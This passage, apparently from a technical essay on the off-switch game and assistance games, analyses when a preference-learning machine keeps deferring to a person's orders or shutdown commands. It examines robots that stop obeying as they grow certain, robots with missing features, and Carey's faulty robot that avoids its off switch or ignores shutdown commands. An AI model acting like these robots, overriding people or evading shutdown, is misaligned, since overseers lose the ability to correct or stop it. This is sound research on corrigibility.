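The third theorem is the exception to this decline. The best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational.

When a rational Alice orders a hotel, Rob can rule out all weights under which another hotel would have been better. The hotel she ordered is best under every remaining set of weights, so it is also best on average, and Rob books it. Rob follows her order for this reason both in the first round, when it knows almost nothing about her, and in the thousandth, when it could have predicted her choice.

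Obedience therefore stays at 100% while D shrinks to zero. Suppose the earlier doctor has a fixed tolerance for risk, θ, and her patients' risk scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2. If she is perfectly rational, the machine learns from each verdict whether θ lies above or below that patient's score. Once her past verdicts have allowed it to narrow θ to a range 0.4 wide, with all values in it equally likely, one patient in ten has a score inside the range. For these patients, the machine would guess her verdict wrong a quarter of the time.

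| Width of the range for θ | Verdicts the machine would guess wrongly | Average D | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 0.0017 | 100% |
| 0.04 | 0.25% | 0.000017 | 100% |

The machine has almost stopped gaining anything by listening, but a designer who recorded only how often it obeyed would see no change. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that in the limiting case, where the machine is certain of a rational person's utility, deferring to her yields exactly as much utility as the best alternative. If sending messages reduces utility by any amount, the machine never defers to her.

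So a machine may still obey when D has reached zero, but only because it is indifferent. That obedience is rather fragile, and it also depends on the person never making a mistake.

### Learning from stated preferences

Most people make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues analyse this case as a signalling game, in which one player knows something and sends the other a message about it. They first published it in the paper whose 1,000 simulations included a machine that never deferred. The person's message is a list of her choices between pairs of options. The machine infers her utility from the list and suggests a replacement for what she does now. It can carry out the suggestion, leave things as they are, or defer to her.

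| | Machine certain of her utility | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational person | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational person | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on how uncertain the machine is |

The machine defers to a boundedly rational person only if it is uncertain about what that person wants. Benavoli and colleagues interpret a refusal to defer as the machine disabling its off switch, and conclude that designers should not build machines that keep only a single best estimate of what people want.

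Uncertainty is not sufficient, however. Let m be the machine's estimate of how much better its suggestion is than the present arrangement, s the standard deviation of that estimate, and τ the size of the random error in the person's judgment of each option. Their formulas for the three payoffs then simplify to

D = (s²/S) × φ(m/S) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/S), where S = √(s² + 2τ²).

As before, φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The formula has the same two parts as the earlier one for a noisily rational person, and the first part disappears when s is zero.

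With τ = 1, the value in their simulations, and m = 0.5, D is about 0.03 at s = 1, so the machine defers. D falls to −0.12 at s = 0.5 and to −0.18 when the machine is certain. The sign changes at about s = 0.92. Representing uncertainty well prevents the machine from being certain too early, but the machine will still stop deferring once it has seen enough of her choices to bring s below about 0.92.

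The way designers collect preferences can also make a person look less reliable than she is. Suppose Alice cares about both quiet and price but hasn't settled how to trade one against the other. If Rob's designers make her choose between a quiet hotel and a cheap one, she may pick the quiet one on Monday and the cheap one on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person who resolves such conflicts by weighing her aims slightly differently each time will look boundedly rational to the machine. Her choices look noisiest where her aims conflict. A machine that is certain of her utility will then never defer to her, even though she has made no mistake.

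Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable. With that change, deferring to a rational person is again never worse than the alternatives. They say the preference data used to train current AI systems generally force a choice, so this flaw is present from the start.

### A robot that doesn't know what matters

Alice's two aims caused trouble because Rob mistook a conflict between them for noise. Rob makes a similar mistake when Alice cares about a feature that is missing from its model. Omitting the feature violates the second premise of the convergence argument, that the true rule is among those the machine considers.

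Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others too many. The robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the correct model, and their A still rose to the maximum, because a robot can learn that a feature has a weight of zero. The robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and their A could be negative, meaning they would have done better to follow every order.

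The reason is clearest in an extreme case where Rob knows only about price. If Alice likes low prices, the cheapest of the ten hotels is best, and if she likes high prices, the most expensive one is. No weight on price could make a mid-priced hotel the best choice, so Rob will never book one on her orders, however many times she asks.

The simulation's settings also let us estimate how badly such a robot does in the long run. Because the hidden features are independent of the visible ones, their influence on Alice's orders looks like random error to Rob. Rob still learns the right relative weights on the visible features, and its eventual reward is proportional to the length of the part of Alice's weight vector that covers them. A robot that obeys blindly earns about 3.3 per round.

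| Features Rob knows, out of 10 | Rob's eventual reward | A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.9 | −1.4 |

Rob matches the reward from following Alice's orders when it knows about half the features. It can miss several and still do better because Alice is a fairly erratic judge who gets only about 70% of the possible reward. If she were more accurate, Rob would need to know more of the features before it could do better by disobeying her.

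Rob can't detect the negative numbers in the last column. The first theorem holds within whatever model a robot has, so an ideal reasoner with missing features will always calculate that its own A is zero or more. More orders don't help, because they make Rob more certain of its weights on the visible features while it still treats everything else about her orders as error.

Rob therefore calculates that it no longer has an incentive to defer. The original reason for deferring to Alice is still as good as it ever was, because her next order might reveal that the hotel Rob prefers is unbearably noisy, but Rob can no longer recognise that reason.

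Extra evidence can also make a robot perform worse. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports a simulation in which 500 artificial people each taught a robot arm a task by giving one demonstration and then ten stated preferences. When the robot's model included only two of the three relevant features, it performed worse as they gave more preferences, because it treated feedback about the missing feature as feedback about the other two.

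Milli and colleagues infer that designers should err towards giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple, because a robot with too many features learns more slowly but obeys in the meantime. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves a similar asymmetry for mistakes about how people teach: a robot does worse if it mistakes ordinary behaviour for a lesson than if it makes the opposite mistake. The advice on complexity seems right, but adding irrelevant features only helps if the model also includes the relevant ones, such as how much noise the robot makes.

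A robot with complete features can still have a programming mistake in its reward function. Carey (2017) gives an example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a reply to Milli and colleagues. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) The person has a hidden parameter that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 to her if the parameter is 0 and −50 if it is 1, while a safe action is always worth 1. The robot has the correct reward function with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, a sign is wrong, and the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 54 instead of −50 when the parameter is 1.

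The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she says, even if it has learned her parameter perfectly, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. A faulty robot and a parameter of 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever orders she gives.

Adding an off switch doesn't change this if the robot decides for itself whether to shut down. When Carey instead has the robot always shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The faulty robot will still avoid situations in which the person can press the switch, if it finds a way to.

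The faulty robot in this example is certain of something false. Its designers might have avoided this by making it uncertain about its reward function too, but Carey replies that they would have to do the same for everything that could possibly matter, which makes the calculations intractable. He prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

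### Noticing that something is missing

A robot might instead detect that its model is wrong and go back to obeying. Milli and colleagues propose a test based on the first order a person gives. They prove that a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate, kept within a large but finite limit, will follow this order as long as some set of weights would make the order the best one. No other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient to a first order. Even the ideal robot may refuse if its prior counts strongly against the order.

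With ten hotels and ten features, each hotel is almost certain to be the best under some weighting of the features, so a robot with the right model should follow any first order. If its model includes only price, Rob can follow only orders for the cheapest or most expensive hotel, roughly one order in five.

The test works as follows:

1. For an initial burn-in period, Rob obeys every order.
2. It takes each of these orders separately, as though it were the first, and estimates Alice's weights from that order alone.
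3. It checks whether it would have followed the order on the basis of that estimate.
4. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimate. Otherwise it obeys her for good.

With a burn-in of ten orders, robots with missing features had a higher A than robots that skipped the test. Robots with no missing features did as well as before.

This result is attractive because it gives the robot a reason to obey even after it has learned. But the test only detects orders that no weights could explain, and such orders become rare when the robot knows many features or the person has few options. A robot that knew nine of the ten features would pass the test every time. In the simulation the missing feature hardly matters, since the robot would still earn about 4.5 per round, but it could matter a lot if that feature were whether the hotel had a fire escape.

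The off-switch game is harder still because the person has only two options, allow and stop, and a single visible feature is enough to explain either one. A hospital system that had only patients' temperatures to go on could explain any single verdict as the doctor's preference for or against high temperatures. It would pass the burn-in test and start overruling her. To detect its mistake, the system would have to compare many verdicts and find that no single rule explains them all.

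Carey describes another way a robot with a broken model could pass the test. Suppose the robot can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one when it intends either. During the burn-in, it watches the person choose the good action and predicts her choices perfectly, but afterwards it always does the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every later command to shut down.

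*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more gradual check. The robot jointly estimates what the person wants and how well any of the goals it can represent explains what she does. If none of them explains it well, the robot learns less from her input.

In a test of this approach, 12 people pushed a robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. In two of the four tasks, the correction concerned something the robot had no feature for. On these tasks, the robot that estimated its own confidence came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that always relied on its model (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference on the other two tasks. Participants also reported that the robot that estimated its confidence made fewer unwanted changes to parts of the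 task they had been happy with.

The study measures what the robot learned, not whether it obeyed. Learning less from a correction differs from giving the person control, but the same signal could be used for both. A robot that finds it can't explain a person's orders could stop acting on its estimate and do as she says, which is the aim of Milli and colleagues' test.

The signal can fail when a known feature happens to vary with an unknown one. In another experiment, 12 people moved the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the body, but it had one for distance from a laptop. Some of the movements also kept the cup away from the laptop, and from one such movement the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Data from all 12 people lowered its confidence, because the others had ignored the laptop.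 Bobu and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in robots with richer sets of possible goals, since some goal will nearly always fit. These robots would need more varied evidence to discover that they are wrong.

Low confidence can also have different causes, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a robot that is missing the person's goal from one that has the wrong model of how she makes mistakes.

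## Skill and goals that behaviour cannot tell apart

The convergence argument works only if a person's verdicts distinguish between the rules the machine is considering. But when the person is noisily rational, some differences between types never show up in her verdicts, however long the machine watches.

Suppose Alice is choosing between a quiet hotel and a central one, and the quiet one is worth U more to her. As before, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β is the noise in her choices. She picks the quiet hotel 88% of the time if U is 2 and β is 1, and also if U is 4 and β is 2. Because the probability depends only on the ratio U/β, Rob can't tell from her choices whether she is careful and has little at stake or is careless and has a lot at stake.

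Her choices depend only on the ratio U/β. This is also true with ten hotels and ten features, because doubling every weight and the noise leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. Rob can learn the ratio as precisely as it needs to, but it can never learn the scale of U or β from her choices.

### When the scale matters

The tie is often harmless when Rob only has to choose a hotel. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate acts the same whatever level of noise it assumes for her. If it assumes twice the true level, it estimates weights twice as large, and the same hotel still scores highest. They suggest this may explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common method for inferring goals from behaviour, works well in practice even though it amounts to fixing the noise at 1.

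The ideal robot, which averages over its whole posterior, lacks this protection. Its prior favours weights of a certain size, so its assumption about noise affects how much an order can change its beliefs. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 20% chance that the quiet hotel is 1 better for Alice and an 80% chance that it is 1 worse, and she orders it. If Rob assumes her noise is 0.5, the chance that it is better rises to 65% and he books the hotel, but if he assumes her noise is 2, the chance rises to just 29% and he refuses. The maximum likelihood robot would book it in both cases.

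Multiplying all the stakes and the noise by the same number scales D by that number too and leaves its sign unchanged. The machine therefore needs to know the scale only if asking loses a fixed amount of value. Suppose moving Alice to the quiet hotel is equally likely to gain or lose her 2, and her noise is 1. Ceding control is then worth 0.76 more than Rob's best choice alone. If the stake and the noise both double, to 4 and 2, it is worth 1.52 more. If interrupting Alice reduces her payoff by 1, Rob should ask her in the second case but not in the first, yet he can never tell from her choices which case he is in.

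Outside information can determine the scale. If Rob knew what one of Alice's choices was worth to her, it could work out her noise from how often she got that choice wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits noise this way when the goal is already known. Conversely, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that once the noise is known, behaviour determines the goal, apart from changes that don't affect which plans are better.

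Choices can also leave unclear whether an option is worth having at all. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that adding the same amount to the value of every option leaves a noisily rational person's choices unchanged. So Rob could learn exactly how Alice ranks ten hotels without learning whether she would rather stay at home. A verdict in the off-switch game does show this, because the person giving it compares an action with doing nothing.

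Errors about noise do less harm than most other errors about how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyse tasks in which a person plans several steps ahead. A machine that is wrong about how noisy her choices are still ranks plans correctly. But one that is even slightly wrong about how much she discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can infer a goal almost unrelated to hers. These are worst cases, and a machine that considered fewer possible goals might avoid some of them.

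A machine that assumes nothing about how a person turns goals into actions is even worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any goal is then compatible with any behaviour. Suppose a doctor allows nine in ten discharges of a certain kind of patient. The machine would see the same verdicts whether discharge is good for these patients and the doctor is right 90% of the time, or discharge is bad for them and the doctor is right only 10% of the time.

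Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the goal and the person's skill makes the description barely longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs some assumptions it can't get from observation alone. One example would be that doctors are usually right.

### Estimating skill and goals together

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, propose a way for a robot to estimate a person's skill and goals together. They define expertise as the ability to choose actions that serve one's own goals, and measure it by the noise β, which is lower for an expert. A person's goals are again a set of weights on features, such as the length of a route and whether it enters a restricted area. The robot watches the person steer a vehicle across a map and infers both the weights and the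 noise.

Their first method lists a limited number of combinations of weights and noise and applies Bayes' rule to each. Their second method samples from a continuous range to find a combination that explains the demonstrations well. The first method is about four times faster, but it can only find combinations on its list.

They tested the first method in 300 simulated cases, with 20 demonstrations in each. After five demonstrations, the robot had usually worked out whether the simulated person's expertise was high, medium or low. It needed about 15 to work out her weights. They also measured regret, meaning how badly the robot misjudged the value of different situations when it used the goal it had inferred. Regret was about 100 times larger for a robot that assumed the wrong level of expertise than for one that estimated expertise and goals together.

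Regret was about six times larger when the true combination was missing from the list than when it was included. In a separate comparison with 40 demonstrations, also with the true combination missing, the list method had about 2.5 times the regret of the continuous method.

The robot can estimate both skill and goals only because the method adds assumptions that separate them. In the list method, each person's weights add up to 1, which treats everyone as having the same total amount at stake, and the robot attributes any remaining inconsistency to lack of skill. Alice's expertise score therefore measures her noise relative to her stakes, so it would be the same if she cared twice as much about everything and were twice as noisy.

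The continuous method lets the total vary, but it limits the size of the weights and starts from a bell-shaped prior for the noise, centred on about 5. When two combinations of weights and noise fit the demonstrations equally well, the limits and the prior determine which one the method favours. Both methods also fix the direction of each preference in advance, for example by assuming that nobody wants a longer route. This rules out the explanation that a person is skilfully pursuing the opposite goal.

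Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also applied the list method to six real people. Each had marked preferred roads and restricted areas on a map of a simulated warehouse and then steered a robot across it once. Two of them made very similar trips:

| | Steps | Wrong way on a road | Entered a restricted area | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 02 | 130 | 15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| User 07 | 132 | 15 | 0 | 0.87 |

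The posterior for user 07 had two peaks. This person might have been skilled but indifferent to using the roads, or unskilled and indifferent to avoiding the restricted areas. More trips might have shown which was true. But nobody knew what the users really wanted, so the estimates could not be checked directly.

Later methods rely on different assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) assumes several people share one true goal, and models each person's lack of skill partly as a distorted view of that goal. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot request new demonstrations that focus on particular features, and assumes people make fewer mistakes about a feature when asked to attend to it. A hospital system might ask a doctor to pay attention to patients' breathing. If breathing still didn't affect her verdicts, the system would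 conclude that it didn't matter to her, though she might not have looked.

### One move that fits two goals

More evidence would break some ties, but the machine has to act before it gets any. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Only the person knows which of two shapes she wants. Two blocks already form a stack, and she places the third before the robot places the fourth. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

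The robot starts with a probability b that she wants the low shape, and it assumes that she will place her block as she would if she were working alone. She puts it at the side. That is the only good move for the low shape, but it is one of two equally good moves for the tall one, so someone who wanted the tall shape would make it half the time. The robot's new probability that she wants the low shape is

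b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is 0.2, it rises only to 0.33. The robot still thinks she probably wants the tall shape, so it puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. Putting her own block on top wouldn't have helped, because the robot would then have been sure she wanted the tall shape and put the last block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, she has no way to get the low shape.

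Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also give a general formula. Suppose her move is one of k best moves for the true goal and one of m best moves for the other goal, where m is at least k. The robot's probability for the true goal is then at most mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). A more rational person can't raise this cap, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

The cap applies to a single move. If she wanted the low shape every time, each block she put at the side would double the odds in favour of that shape, from 1:4 to 1:2, then 1:1, then 2:1. The robot would build the right shape on the third attempt. But it could not tell high stakes from low noise, however many attempts it saw.

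### Reading moves as signals

The robot can get past the cap by assuming that she chose her move partly to inform it. Suppose she thinks she is working with a robot that reads moves literally and sometimes makes mistakes. She should then put her block on top if she wants the tall shape, because this leaves the robot in no doubt about what to do next, and at the side if she wants the low shape. A robot that expects her to reason like this will treat a block at the side as a signal for the low shape, and its probability for that shape approaches 1 whatever its prior was.

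This requires people to anticipate how the robot will interpret them and to act on that almost without error. They also need to be able to signal their goal without giving anything up. In this game they can, because someone who wants the tall shape can build it equally well by starting on top. But when b is below one third, she prefers that move only because the robot might make mistakes. If a literal robot never made any, she would get the tall shape either way.

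The robot can do worse by expecting signals from people who aren't sending them. Suppose one person in five really does want the low shape. The robot would then build the wrong shape this often:

| | Robot reads moves literally | Robot reads moves as signals |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 20% | 40% |
| Person signals | 20% | 0% |

The 40% are people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side. In this example, reading moves as signals reduces mistakes only if more than half of people signal.

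*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* used data from 60 people who moved across a grid where tiles of some colours lost them points. Some of them knew that another person would learn from their route. Only 70.0% of this group fitted a model of teaching better than a model of someone acting alone. Even with this group, a robot that read routes literally identified which tiles lost points at least as accurately as a robot that assumed people were teaching. The 30% who didn't fit the teaching model accounted for only part of this result. The paper also proves that one model can predict what people do better than another and still be worse at inferring what they want.

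Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that reads people's moves as signals gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block game, a person with such a robot always has a move that will get her the shape she wants, and she could discover it after a failure or two. With the literal robot, she may have no such move. This is a good argument for a robot that someone uses every day, but it is less convincing for one she uses once without knowing how it interprets her.

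### Doubt that a verdict can't reduce

Even if a machine can never fully separate a person's skill from her goals, it does not necessarily have a reason to defer to her. As seen earlier, a machine that expects to learn nothing from her verdict acts on the average of the possibilities despite its doubt.

Suppose Rob has learned that Alice is better off in the quiet hotel, but can't tell whether the gap in value is 2 with noise of 1 or 4 with noise of 2. It considers these equally likely, so booking the quiet hotel is worth 3 on average. Alice would allow the booking 88% of the time in either case, so Rob can't learn from her answer which is true. Ceding control is worth 88% of 3, or 2.64, which makes D −0.36. Rob will always be uncertain about the size of the gap, but that gives it no reason to defer.

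The doctor who allows nine in ten discharges is a more worrying case. Suppose the hospital system assigns a 70% probability to the explanation that discharge is good for these patients and she is usually right, and 30% to the explanation that discharge is bad for them and she is usually wrong. She says "stop" one time in ten under either explanation, so hearing it doesn't change the probabilities. With payoffs of +1 and −1, discharging is worth 0.4 and ceding control is worth 0.36. The system therefore overrules her, even though it assigns a 30% probability to harming every one of these patients.

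More verdicts would never reduce that 30%. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can already predict everything a person does. Watching her longer gives it no new information, and it still can't determine what she wants. The hospital system would need another kind of evidence, such as what happened to the patients after they went home.

In the block game, however, a verdict would help. After the person puts her block at the side, the robot gives the tall shape a probability of two thirds. Suppose the robot now proposes to put the last block on top, and she can stop it. A correct block is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and leaving the shape unfinished is worth 0. Acting without waiting for her verdict is then worth 1/3. Waiting is worth 2/3 if she is perfectly rational, so D is 1/3. The verdict helps because her earlier move fit both shapes, but she would allow this block only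 if she wanted the tall one.

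## A new private observation in every case

In the block game, the person had only one thing to convey, so a robot that had learned which shape she wanted would have nothing left to ask her. But a doctor on her rounds notices something new in each case, such as the grey face of a patient she sees this morning. However many of her past verdicts the machine has studied, it can't learn from them what she will see tomorrow.

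### Why the machine's own guess doesn't improve

In the small model, an action is worth +1 or −1 and D = q − max(p, 1 − p). If the machine assigns p = 0.5 to every patient and the doctor relies on a private cue that is right 80% of the time, then q = 0.8 and D = 0.3 on the first day.

In the earlier example of convergence, discharge was either always good or always bad for one kind of patient, so each verdict was also evidence about the next patient. In this example, patients differ in ways the record doesn't show. If the doctor allows a discharge, the machine's probability that this patient was ready to go home rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but its probability for the next patient stays at 0.5. The table compares the two situations for a doctor with q = 0.8 who happens to allow every discharge.

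| "Allows" heard so far | p, if one answer covers all patients | D | p, if each patient differs | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.941 | −0.141 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.985 | −0.185 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The last column stays at 0.3 for ever. The machine can learn q, but here it can't do so from the verdicts alone. If the doctor's mistakes are equally common in both directions, she allows half of all discharges at p = 0.5 whatever her skill, so the machine has to compare her verdicts with how the patients fared. If she was right about 80 patients out of 100, her skill is about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.04, and D is safely above zero.

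Learning her skill therefore settles whether the machine should defer. If q is greater than max(p, 1 − p), the machine keeps deferring. If q is smaller, the machine stops and has no reason to start again while its patients look the same.

Patients usually vary in how clear their cases look. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and q is still 0.8. D is positive for the 60% of patients whose p lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the machine can decide about the others alone. Ceding control in the unclear cases is worth an average of 0.09 per patient across all patients. Over patients 100 to 1,000, that adds up to about 81, compared with about 0.29 for the doctor with a fixed tolerance for risk, although the typical stakes were much the same.

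These figures assume that the doctor relies only on her cue. A doctor who also reads the record, and weighs the two correctly, will let a 90% patient leave even when her cue is unfavourable, because the patient's chance of doing well is still 69%. D is then zero for such patients instead of −0.1, so obeying her neither helps nor harms them.

### The condition for a floor

The same reasoning works for any payoffs. Suppose the machine already knows the doctor's type, meaning her rule and her skill, and can see all the visible facts of the case. Averaging over cases that look like this one,

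D = min( E[U | allow] × Pr(allow), E[−U | stop] × Pr(stop) ).

This extends the earlier formula for a perfectly rational person to one who makes mistakes. The first quantity is what ceding control gains over switching off, and the second is what it gains over acting at once. On its own, the machine would choose the better of switching off and acting at once, so D is the smaller gain.

D is therefore positive exactly when the cases she would allow are good on average and the cases she would stop are bad on average. Her verdict can then still change the best action, even though the machine knows everything about her that stays the same from one case to the next. Wängberg and colleagues analysed the single-round game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

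This value of D also sets a floor while the machine is still learning. To see why, compare a machine that knows the doctor's type with one that doesn't:

1. Ceding control is worth the same to both on average, because her verdict doesn't depend on what the machine knows about her.
2. Choosing alone is worth at least as much to the machine that knows her type, because free information never makes a choice worse on average.
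3. Subtracting, D for the machine that doesn't know her type is at least the average of D over the types it considers possible.

If D would be at least 0.1 for every type on the machine's list, it is at least 0.1 from the start. As the posterior concentrates on the true type, D settles at the value for that type. Watching more cases of the same kind can't then push D below that value, because once the machine knows her type and today's visible facts, earlier days give no more information about today's cue.

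The second step also explains why learning a skill level differs from learning a rule. The machine can apply a rule to the next patient, so learning one makes it better at choosing alone, and D falls. Learning the doctor's skill level gives it no information about the next patient. In the earlier example with p = 0.7, her skill was equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, and D was 0.05. Once the machine learns her skill, D becomes either −0.1 or 0.2, which is still 0.05 on average. But the machine can now stop deferring if her skill is 0.6, so the gain it can expect from having her available rises from 0.05 to 0.1.

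Most experts presumably combine a rule with things they notice. Suppose the hospital system has learned the doctor's rule completely, and 90% of the patients who pass it would do well at home. The doctor also looks at each of these patients and stops the discharge if their face is grey. She stops the discharge of 60% of those who would do badly at home and 2% of those who would do well.

The system can get her verdict right 92% of the time by always predicting "allow". Yet out of every 1,000 patients, she stops 60 who would have done badly and only 18 who would have done well, so D is 0.042. A machine can therefore predict a person's verdicts very well and still have a reason to defer to her.

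Unpredictability alone doesn't give the machine a reason to obey the doctor either. If she wrongly stopped 7% of the healthy patients, her verdicts would be harder to predict than before, but she would stop 63 healthy patients for every 60 sick ones, and D would be −0.003.

### The partially observable off-switch game

So far, the machine has had no relevant information that the doctor lacked. In practice, it may have read a laboratory result that she hasn't. In Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, both the human and the machine can have private information.

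The game starts in a randomly chosen state of the world. The person and the machine each receive an observation of it that the other doesn't see. They then move as in the original game, and Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

The machine never needs to wait for a person whose observation is redundant. Proposition 4.3 also covers the reverse case. If the machine's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the machine always waits, even if neither it nor the person sees the whole state. In the original off-switch game, for example, the machine's observation is redundant because it sees nothing that the person doesn't.

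The proof is simplest when the machine can work out exactly what the person sees, because it can then work out what she would do and do it without waiting. If her observation is only a noisy copy of the machine's, the proof replaces it with a perfect copy. This change can't lower the best achievable payoff, and the machine no longer needs to wait. The resulting plan never uses her observation, so it works equally well in the original game.

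A new private cue is not redundant, however long the machine has watched the doctor. But the theorem doesn't imply that the machine should wait whenever her cue is not redundant. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, her cue gives the machine information about the patient, but the machine still does at least as well without her.

When both sides know something useful, the best policy may be to defer only some of the time. Garber and colleagues illustrate this with the File Deletion Game. A person wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability. Only she knows which. Her AI assistant has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

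| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person must decide by the version alone, because she can't see the code. On version 1.0, running the code loses 1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it gains 2 on average, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Its payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. An assistant that never asked would get 1/2, since it would gain 1 on average from legacy code and break even on modern code.

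The person is perfectly rational and knows something the assistant doesn't, but it still shouldn't ask her about legacy code. Her answers suit modern code, where more is at stake. If the assistant asked about legacy code, she would stop it on version 1.0, where it would gain 3 by acting, and allow it on version 2.0, where it would lose 1.

### The same game every day

The version with many rounds described here extends the game of Garber and colleagues and is not one of their results.

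Suppose the assistant has a new piece of code every day, while the person's computer keeps the same version. The first time the assistant asks about modern code, it learns the version from her verdict. From then on it can run all the code that fits and discard the rest. This is worth 1.5 a day if she has version 1.0 and 2.5 if she has version 2.0, so the average is 2, and deferring to her adds nothing.

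The assistant also loses little while learning. If it never sees the results of running code, it should run any legacy code without asking until the first modern code arrives. Its expected total loss is 0.5 compared with an assistant that knew the version from the start, however long the game lasts.

Now suppose the person works at a different computer every day, and each computer is equally likely to have either version. Yesterday's verdict reveals only which version yesterday's computer had. The assistant gets 7/4 a day by asking about modern code and 1/2 a day by never asking, so deferral is worth 5/4 a day indefinitely.

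| Average payoff per day | Same version every day | New version every day |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Asking when it helps | 2, after one question | 7/4 |
| Added by deferring once the assistant has learned all it can | 0 | 5/4 |

If the person gave the wrong verdict one time in ten, deferral would still add 1 a day, down from 5/4.

Repeating a game with private information isn't enough to create a floor. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses many rounds in which the person privately knows her goals and the machine privately knows how good its proposals are. The situation can change each round, but both pieces of private information stay the same.

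In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot has detected a failing shelf bracket that its operator can't see. If the robot goes ahead with its high-speed grasp, it drops the item or topples the stack nine times in ten, and the operator then knows about the hazard. The robot's information therefore stops being private, just as a doctor's fixed rule does. Tong proves that the operator also learns the truth when the results are less clear-cut, but more slowly, and leaves open the question of which policy is best over many rounds.

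### What the person can't put into words

The person with a different computer every day could do better by typing in the version number than by allowing or stopping the assistant's code. The assistant would then run the code only when it fits that version, which is worth 2 a day instead of 7/4, and it would never need to wait for her decision.

This is a case of Corollary 5.6 in the paper by Garber and colleagues, the result mentioned earlier about a person who can report everything she observes. Her report makes her observation redundant. The corollary also applies in the other direction, so if the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, it could always defer to her, and that would be worth 2 as well.

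The assistant still needs the person to report what she sees every day, because it has no other way to find out the version. It therefore has reason to consult her, but no need to give her control. If the main purpose of her verdict was safety, this is a serious loss, because she can no longer stop the assistant when it misreads her report or has the wrong goal.

A new private cue therefore gives the machine a lasting reason to cede control only if the person can't pass the cue on, perhaps because there is no time or because she doesn't know what the cue is.

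The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind tacit. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) writes, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example is riding a bicycle, which people can do without knowing how they keep their balance. Medical students can read about symptoms in a textbook but have to learn at the bedside how a disease looks.

Recognising a face is similar. Polanyi describes how British police worked with a witness to build up a likeness from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. The likeness was only one clue among others, although the same witness might have picked the person out of a line-up at once.

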